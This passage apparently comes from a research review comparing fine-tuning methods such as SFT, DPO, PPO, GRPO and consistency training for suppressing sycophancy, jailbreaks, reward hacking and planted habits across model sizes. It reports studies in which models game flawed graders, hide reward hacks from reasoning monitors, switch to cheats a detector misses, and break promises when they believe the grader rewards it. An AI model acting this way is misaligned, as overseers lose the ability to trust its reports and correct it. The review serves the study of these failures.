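|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% | 38.3% | 28.0% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% | 20.0% | 28.1% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9% | 26.0% | 33.9% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2% | 20.5% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% | 10.8% | 27.0% | 18.6% |

BCT reduced sycophancy in all five models. The raw sycophancy rates make its effect look less consistent than it was, because they include ordinary mistakes, which small models make more often. If these mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, they account for about 13 points of Gemma 2 2B's 51% but only 3 points of Gemini's 14%. With these mistakes subtracted, BCT reduced sycophancy by 33% to 45%, with no clear trend by model size.

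A separate experiment supports the 13-point figure. Irpan and colleagues copied Gemma 2 2B's internal activity on the plain question into its processing of the same question with the hint, which should remove nearly all the hint's influence. The model then chose the user's answer 14% of the time. Its knowledge of the right answers was therefore mostly intact, and none of the treatments in the table brought the rate close to 14%.

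DPO's results changed far more. Its reduction shrank from 23 points to 1.5 points between the two Gemma 2 models but was similar for the two Gemma 3 models (4.0 and 4.7 points). On Gemini, DPO nearly doubled the exploit rate.

These results track the models' untreated rates of sycophancy more closely than their sizes. DPO helped most where the untreated model was most sycophantic, helped a little on the three models in the middle, and did harm where sycophancy was rare. The way the researchers built the pairs may explain this. If a model ignores the hint, its answers to the plain and hinted questions reach the same conclusion, and the pair differs only in wording. Most of Gemini's pairs were probably like this. Razin and colleagues found that pairs of similar responses can cause likelihood displacement, which could have happened here too. This is a hypothesis based on only five models, but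 it would be easy to test by training only on the pairs in which the hint changed the answer.

Each result comes from the best run in a sweep of learning rates, which makes DPO's failure on Gemini odd, because a low enough learning rate would have left the model close to its original 14%. Either the sweep did not go that low or results on the validation questions were a poor guide to results on the test. The error bars of about one point account only for the choice of test questions.

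SFT on older answers reduced general ability the most, but the loss was not proportional to model size. Accuracy on plain questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4% for Gemini and from 61.0% to 52.8% for Gemma 2 2B, while it changed by less than 2 points for the other three models. BCT changed accuracy by less than 2 points in every model.

### Jailbreaks in the same models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse, for example by asking it to play a character without rules. For jailbreaks, the researchers applied the same treatments but kept only examples in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbroken version. Every DPO pair therefore contained a refusal and a harmful answer.

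The table shows the share of jailbreaks that succeeded on one test, and then the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model still answered. The older answers came from the previous generation of Google models, and the researchers did not run that treatment on Gemma 2.

| Model | Untreated | BCT | DPO | SFT on older answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% / 95.2% | 2.1% / 92.2% | 2.2% / 88.6% | – |
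| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% / 93.3% | 3.5% / 90.5% | 1.8% / 88.5% | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% / 98.1% | 33.7% / 92.4% | 20.8% / 91.4% | 3.9% / 81.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% / 97.1% | 11.0% / 89.4% | 5.6% / 76.2% | 6.1% / 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% / 98.1% | 2.9% / 73.1% | 3.5% / 63.8% | 11.2% / 87.5% |

DPO matched or outperformed BCT on nearly every model, including Gemini. Its poor result on Gemini's sycophancy was therefore not a general failure on large or capable models. This fits the explanation based on the preference pairs.

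Model family mattered as much as size. After BCT, Gemma 3 4B's jailbreak rate was 32 percentage points higher than Gemma 2 2B's, while the rates of the two Gemma 2 models were within 2 points of each other. Within Gemma 3, the larger model was easier to protect against jailbreaks.

This protection may increase refusals of harmless requests more in larger models. DPO lowered helpfulness by about 7 points in Gemma 3 4B, 21 points in Gemma 3 27B and 34 points in Gemini. But the drop didn't grow with model size within Gemma 2, and the helpfulness test has only 105 requests, so each figure could be off by 5 to 10 points. Irpan and colleagues also note that they chose runs by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and that some milder BCT settings on Gemini preserved more helpfulness.

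### When the fault is already there without a hint

BCT assumes that the model behaves well on the plain prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tests what happens when this is false, using 108 model organisms built from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained them with BCT or one of six other methods for making a model consistent with itself.

In models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, BCT reduced reward hacking by an average of 48.5 percentage points and emergent misalignment by 17.5, but raised sycophancy by 10. The sycophancy result is less certain because sycophancy fell in 7 of the 20 runs. However, a related method that matches internal activity instead of answers raised sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs.

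This is consistent with the Gemma results. Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose answers to plain questions were usually not sycophantic. The model organisms in the later study were often sycophantic even when answering plain questions, so BCT trained them to repeat that sycophancy.

Earlier training had a larger effect than any measured for model size. Across the five methods that fine-tune a model on its own selected or revised answers, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models that had received only pretraining, but fell by 0.2 points in versions that had also received instruction training. Before using BCT against sycophancy, a developer should therefore check how the model answers without a hint.

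In this study, the effect on reward hacking may also have reversed with model size. The same five methods usually reduced reward hacking in the smaller models but increased it in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, while eliminating emergent misalignment there. The researchers ran one seed per setting at that size and call the result exploratory. They did not run BCT on the 70B models, so its effect on models that large is unknown.

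Replacing some of the training answers for an 8B organism with answers from the original, well-behaved 8B model reduced reward hacking further, while using answers from the stronger 70B version made the treatment less effective. As with the answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a close match to the model being trained may matter as much as the quality of the answers.

### The two main comparisons by model

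The five-method report and *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* together cover three model sizes. The table shows suppression rates for planted hint-following, in percentage points, with the five-method report's figures averaged over its three habits. The figures can only be compared within a study, because the five-method report uses raw exploit rates and the other paper uses flip-based rates.

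| Study | Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-method report | SFT | 92 | 69 | 89 |
| | PPO | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| | GRPO | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| | DPO | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* | SFT | – | 68 | 64 |
| | GRPO | – | −3 | 64 |
| | SFT, then GRPO | – | 71 | 63 |

SFT worked on all three models. GRPO worked on the 3B model and failed on the 4B one, so its results do not simply follow size. The mixed results on the 20B model probably reflect how rigid the planted habit was in each study.

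This is also not a fair test of size. The three models come from different companies, and in the five-method report, the largest was trained on a different system from the other two. GPT-OSS-20B also has a different architecture, a mixture of experts, which uses only about 3.6 billion of its parameters per token, so by that measure it is no larger than Qwen3-4B.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* concludes that GRPO can damage the abilities of smaller models. The main evidence is that Qwen3-4B lost accuracy, but the reward or something else about that model could have caused the loss, rather than its size. Testing Qwen3 models of several sizes with the same planted habit would help separate these explanations.

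### A ranking that reversed on mathematics

The clearest example of the methods' ranking changing with model size comes from a study of mathematics, not unwanted behaviour. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained four sizes of Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy for some of the methods.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
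|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO (a version of GRPO) | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

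where $\gamma$ is the margin that the preferred response should reach. SimPO was the worst of these methods at 1.5B and the best at 7B. SFT beat DPO by 5 points at 1.5B and trailed it by 7 at 7B.

Li trained all the parameters of the smaller models but trained the 7B model with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. At 3B, LoRA and full training gave similar results for the three methods tested both ways, so LoRA probably did not cause the reversal.

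However, much of the reversal comes from formatting. The main score counts an answer only if it appears in the expected format. Under more lenient scoring, the 7B model trained with SFT gains 3.9 points, to about 80%, and the SimPO model loses 4.9, to about 81%. Formatting also explains the strange dip at 3B, where the untrained model gets 62.9% under lenient scoring.

The source of the training answers may also have contributed. SFT used the solutions supplied with GSM8K, while the preference pairs came from the model's own attempts. The small models learned a great deal from the GSM8K solutions, but a model that already solves three-quarters of the problems may have little to learn from them.

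The SGRPO results stop at 1.5B, so they cannot show whether reinforcement learning keeps its lead in larger models. They do suggest one reason it might improve with size. With four responses per problem, the untrained models' accuracy implies that about 58% of groups would contain both right and wrong answers at 0.5B, and 77% at 1.5B. These estimates are rough, partly because Li tested the two sizes with different prompts. A larger model will often solve more mathematics problems before training, but it won't necessarily ignore a planted hint more often, so the advantage may not apply to unwanted behaviour.

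Even within mathematics, the methods' rankings on one benchmark did not transfer well to another. At 1.5B parameters, the best of five methods beat the worst by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.54 points on the harder MATH problems.

### Do fixes found on small models work on larger ones?

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this more directly in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability.

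The researchers then took a leading method for each fault and repeated the training on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. All ten still improved on a test that the agents had never seen. This is good evidence that a training recipe can also work on a somewhat larger model. In six cases the larger model came from the same family, and the biggest increase among these was from 2 to 9 billion parameters. The 4.7-times increase was from a Llama model to a Phi model, so the family changed as well as the size. The larger models had at most 14 billion parameters.

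No single kind of training won. Of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, 56% mainly used SFT, 28% used DPO or a similar preference method, and 14% used self-distillation. These shares partly reflect what the agents had read, because they tended to settle on whichever method dominated the literature on a fault. The results for particular faults are more informative:

- **Deception:** the best method used SFT on the model's own honest answers, with pairs of true and false statements to stop it from simply contradicting the user.
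- **Sycophancy:** the best method used self-distillation, with a teacher whose internal activity the agents had pushed away from sycophancy.
- **Jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty:** the agents started with SFT and switched to preference methods when those performed better.

Only two of the 1,601 methods used reinforcement learning, because the time limit made it impractical. The study therefore does not show whether PPO or GRPO would have done better with more computing time.

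A follow-up on Qwen3.5-2B compared the kinds of training more closely. The agents again searched for a way to reduce sycophancy, but were limited in which methods they could use. Each method's score is the share of the gap it closed between the untreated model and a perfect result, combined over three tests.

| Allowed training | Best score |
|---|---|
| SFT, public data only | 6.0% |
| SFT, any permitted data | 4.5% |
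| SFT plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

SFT looks much weaker here than in the Gemma experiments, partly because the combined score is a geometric mean, which stays low if a method fails on one test. For example, SFT with free choice of data closed 37% of the gap on one test but 1.1% on another. Each row comes from only one search, so the difference between the two SFT results means little, but the gain from self-distillation is large.

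The agents' winning method used a teacher that had less of the fault than the student. This supports the view that self-distillation failed on Qwen3-4B in the five-method report because its teacher also had the planted habit.

Chen and colleagues report that all ten chosen methods lowered scores on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check for lost ability used 200 test prompts, so it could miss drops of about that size.

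### Models at the frontier

Chen and colleagues also ran week-long searches on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, this time trying to reduce ten faults at once. An AI auditor talked to each treated model in invented scenarios and rated its behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The average rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the 32B model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the 72B model. The two models come from different families, so the larger improvement in the 72B model is not evidence that size matters. In both searches, the strongest treatments made the models refuse harmless requests, much as DPO did with Gemma 3 27B and Gemini.

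In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model at the time. Training on the best dataset, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after its full safety training. So a small amount of data can reduce measured faults even in a very capable model. The experiment varied the data but kept the training method fixed, and did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

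No published study appears to compare SFT, PPO, GRPO and DPO at removing the same behaviour from a frontier-size model. The Gemini experiments come closest, but they include only SFT and DPO. The largest models in *Sleeper Agents* kept a backdoor that the smallest ones lost, so results from small models may not hold for larger ones. A developer can use small models to narrow down the treatments, but should compare the best few again on the model it plans to release.

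## Does training remove the behaviour, or teach the model to satisfy the grader?

Training can do either. A low rate of unwanted behaviour may mean that the model has lost the behaviour, or that it has learned to produce responses that the grader (the program or judge that scores them) wrongly approves. PPO and GRPO are more prone to the second outcome because they search for high-scoring responses, while SFT and DPO mostly reproduce flaws already in their data. Testing with a measure not used in training catches many of these failures, but not all.

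### How each method responds to a flawed signal

SFT copies bad examples along with good ones. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used records of coding agents, half of which showed the agent cheating to pass the tests. They labelled and removed a fifth of the cheating records, which left cheating in about 44% of the remaining data. Qwen3-32B trained on this data cheated on more than about 5% of new tasks, while a model trained on fully cleaned data stayed below that level.

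DPO picks up flaws from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses, as it did when it made OLMo 3 more sycophantic.

PPO and GRPO can find flaws that nobody put in the data. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 chat models with GRPO, using a Llama model to predict how satisfied a simulated user would be with each response. Half of these simulated users wanted approval for something unwise, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. GPT-4.1-mini separately rated how much each response encouraged or flattered the user in a harmful way.

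In a setting where the model acted as a therapist, the highest-scoring responses included both harmful and safe ones, so the models could score well without behaving badly. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in that setting (a correlation of −0.84 between model size and harmful exploitation), but more when the model acted as a general adviser (+0.81). In both settings, the researchers compared how the models treated vulnerable users and other users, because a model can learn to give bad advice only to the people who reward it.

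The search has the same limit that stops GRPO from removing a rigid habit: a model cannot learn an exploit that it never samples.

### Over-optimisation by method

Over-optimisation means that the training score rises while an independent measure of quality falls. A simple model shows how the two come apart. Suppose a reward model gives each response a score $r = q + e$, where $q$ is its true quality and $e$ is an error. If both follow independent normal distributions with a mean of zero, the average error among responses with score $r$ is

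$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid r] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, r$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. If the two are equal, half of a high score is error, and the reward model picks the better of two responses 75% of the time. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, used a reward model that agreed with the preference labels about 70% of the time, which would make about two-thirds of a high score error. That is probably too pessimistic, since the labels contain mistakes too.

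In this simple model, quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. Quality falls when the highest scores go to bad responses of a kind that was rare in the reward model's training data. This happened when Fu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO. The reward kept rising, but after one pass through the data a judge preferred the model's responses to those of the SFT-trained starting model less than 1% of the time. Asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, the model wrote a meaningless string of technical terms and phrases about nebulae and celestial gardens.

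The next experiment compared four methods on human preferences for helpful responses. One was A2C (advantage actor–critic), a relative of PPO that also uses a value function but does not clip its updates. The win rate is the share of 256 test prompts on which GPT-5-nano preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. The table shows where reward rose without a matching rise in win rate.

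| Model | PPO | A2C | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Yes, then collapse | Slightly, late in training | None reported |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes, then collapse | Yes, then collapse | Slightly, late in training | None reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes, then collapse | No | Yes | None reported |
| Qwen3 4B | No | No | No | None reported |

When training collapses, the reward falls along with the win rate, so the model no longer satisfies even the grader. Fu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the value function, which has trouble learning from very large rewards. GRPO has no value function and never collapsed, but it could still over-optimise. On Llama 3.1 8B, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while the reward kept rising. DPO reached a lower reward on that model but a win rate of about 74%.

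DPO probably did well here because it trained directly on the human preferences, without the reward model, so it could not exploit that model's errors. But GRPO did better on Qwen3 4B, where nothing went wrong, finishing at about 84% compared with 77% for DPO.

The comparison is also less even than it looks in the table. On Gemma 2 2B, PPO started to over-optimise after about 10,000 training examples, while the GRPO run ended after about 8,600. GRPO might have over-optimised too if it had continued. Learning rates also differed between methods.

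Limiting how much the model gains from extreme scores reduces over-optimisation. With PPO on Gemma 2 2B, a stronger KL penalty lowered the reward and raised the win rate. Fu and colleagues' method replaces the score with $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a response from the starting model. This value levels off near 1, so the model gains little by raising an already high score. The method prevented PPO's collapses but only partly solved GRPO's problem on Llama, raising the final win rate from 52% to 62%.

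The win rate comes from GPT-5-nano, another language model, which could have its own blind spots. Two of the researchers judged 200 comparisons and agreed with GPT-5-nano about 75% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (78%). That check used a model trained with their improved reward, so it doesn't show how reliable GPT-5-nano is on over-optimised text.

### When a penalty hides the behaviour

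Penalising a shortcut can reduce the visible signs of it without making the model take the shortcut less often.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports a similar effect in a small training run that acted directly on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

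If these figures all describe the same set of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. A team that tracked only the wording would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in hacking-related wording. It also gives developers a reason to keep written reasoning out of the reward, because they may need that reasoning later to find out what a model is doing.

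A penalty on the final output can fail in a similar way. Ward and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on a number puzzle in which the model returns a solution and a program that tests it. The model can cheat by writing a test that always passes, by deleting the rule that it may use each number only once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The researchers' detector caught only the first of these.

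Without a penalty, the model learned to write tests that always pass. With a penalty for detected cheating, it stopped doing this but deleted the rule in about 26% of its responses, up from 1.6% before GRPO. The detector would have rated this model as completely honest. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

The way GRPO calculates advantages explains the switch. An undetected cheat earns the same reward as a correct solution, so it gets the same advantage. A cheat that appears in 1.6% of responses would turn up in about 12% of groups of eight, which is often enough for training to reinforce it. But the researchers deliberately chose tasks where penalties fail, so their result doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

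### Checking with other judges

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* used GPT-4o-mini both to supply GRPO's reward and to measure the broad-trigger organism's misalignment. The researchers checked in two ways whether the low misalignment rates merely reflected that judge's preferences.

First, three other models judged the responses. The table shows the misalignment rates before any retraining, which appear to come from single runs. All three treatments began with SFT.

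| Judge | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | SFT, then PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (also the training judge) | 3.62% | 0.75% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.25% | 1.38% | 0.50% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.75% | 0.50% | 0.13% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 12.05% | 2.88% | 0.12% |

SFT is a useful control because, unlike GRPO, it didn't train on GPT-4o-mini's scores. If GRPO had mainly taught the model to score well with GPT-4o-mini, its lead over SFT should shrink under other judges. Instead the lead grew, from 2.9 points with GPT-4o-mini to between 3.3 and 9.2 points with the others. GRPO's improvement is therefore unlikely to come only from quirks in GPT-4o-mini's scoring.

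Second, the researchers trained PEARL with Nemotron or Qwen3-30B supplying the reward and kept GPT-4o-mini as the test judge. The misalignment rate never exceeded 0.25%, or 2 responses out of 800, even after retraining on 18,000 examples of insecure code. The paper has no matching experiment for ordinary GRPO.

Neither check can rule out a weakness that all the judges share. For example, language models might all give high marks to responses that sound caring and cautious, even when the advice is poor. Asking people to rate some of the responses would help. Eshuijs and colleagues compared their judge's harm ratings with those of three human annotators.

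### Does good behaviour depend on the grader?

A model might also behave well only because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model gives the same responses as one that follows the developers' wishes, so a judge who sees only the responses can't tell the two models apart.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believe about their graders. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

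The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run meant to improve its abilities. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The model also increasingly sided with the grader across 14 coding tests, on choices such as quotation mark style. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, its choices changed comparatively little during training.

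Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. It raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points in the open model gpt-oss-120b.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises well below its original level, so they seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

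Training against a fault might teach a reward-seeking model only that graders penalise the fault in certain situations. The exploit rate would fall, but the fault could return when the model expects a different grader or none at all. More varied training might not help, because a model that correctly predicts each grader's preferences still gets the full reward. Højmark and colleagues raise these as risks but do not test whether SFT, PPO, GRPO or DPO reduces reward-seeking.

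### Keeping reinforcement learning from finding the exploit

Two recent methods prevent a model from learning an exploit during GRPO without needing a perfect detector.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, add a KL penalty that applies in a different context from the training task. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader, which let the model define the test function itself and gave full marks for an empty one. During training, a system prompt told the model to act as a programmer. The penalty applied only to responses without that prompt, and kept them close to the original model's:

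$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta;\, s_{\text{train}}) + w\,\mathbb{E}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big( \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_0, x) \big) \Big]$$

Here $s_{\text{train}}$ is the programmer prompt, $s_0$ is the model's default context and $w$ is the strength of the penalty. The table shows averages over four system prompts.

| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
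|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO | 44.0% | 50% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 38% |
| GRPO with the penalty in the default context | 44.2% | Under 0.1% |

With the programmer prompt itself, the new penalty cut hacking from 49.8% to 0.2%. The ordinary KL penalty also stopped hacking, but eliminated most of the improvement in correct solutions. That improvement is only about 4 or 5 points, and results for a single prompt varied by up to 6 points between runs, so the evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on hacking.

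The researchers suggest that the penalty makes the exploit rarer in the model's samples, so GRPO has fewer chances to reinforce it. But SFT on examples of cheating supplies the exploit directly. A similar penalty during SFT cut cheating in other contexts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but under the training prompt the rate went from 69.0% to 74.2%.

This method suits a model that starts out well behaved. If the starting model already has an unwanted behaviour in its default context, the penalty would tend to preserve it. A developer would then need an earlier version without that behaviour as the reference model.

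The second method, gradient routing, uses an imperfect detector without changing the reward. Ward and colleagues added two small sets of new parameters to Qwen3-8B and kept the model's original parameters fixed. When the detector flagged a response as cheating, training updated only one set, called the forget set. For all other responses, training updated both sets. After training, they deleted the forget set.

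Training did not favour undetected cheats, because detected ones still earned their full reward. Before the deletion, the model wrote tests that always pass in up to 38% of responses. Afterwards, almost no cheating of any kind remained, compared with 26% under the ordinary penalty. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than before GRPO. Routing the updates matters, since deleting one set without it left about 22% cheating.

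Gradient routing often improved performance on the intended task less than a penalty did, perhaps because some useful learning went into the forget set. If the model starts to cheat in every response during training, it has no honest solutions to learn from. The reinforcement-learning experiments used simple detectors and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and did not test whether routing can remove a habit stored in the original parameters.

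### What to measure before claiming suppression

A developer should record the training score and an independent measure at several points during training, not just at the end. Doing this would have revealed GRPO's decline on Llama 3.1 8B, where an earlier version of the model would have been better to keep.

The independent measure should come from a hidden test or from a judge that did not supply the reward or choose the training data. People should also read some of the responses, including the highest-scoring ones, where the grader's errors are most likely. If a fault takes several forms, the test has to include forms that the training grader could not detect. Results should be reported separately for different kinds of user and prompt, because a model that misbehaves only where misbehaviour earns reward can still score well on average.

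If a model reasons before answering, the developer should count all the shortcuts in its final answers and actions, including those the reasoning doesn't mention. If the unmentioned share is higher after the training meant to suppress shortcuts than before it, the reasoning has become less useful for monitoring.

Finally, the developer can test whether the improvement depends on the model's beliefs about its grader by fine-tuning two copies of the treated model on opposite descriptions of what the grader rewards, then comparing their behaviour. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is less reliable. Højmark and colleagues found examples of models recognising such a prompt as a test and choosing the answer they thought the evaluator wanted.
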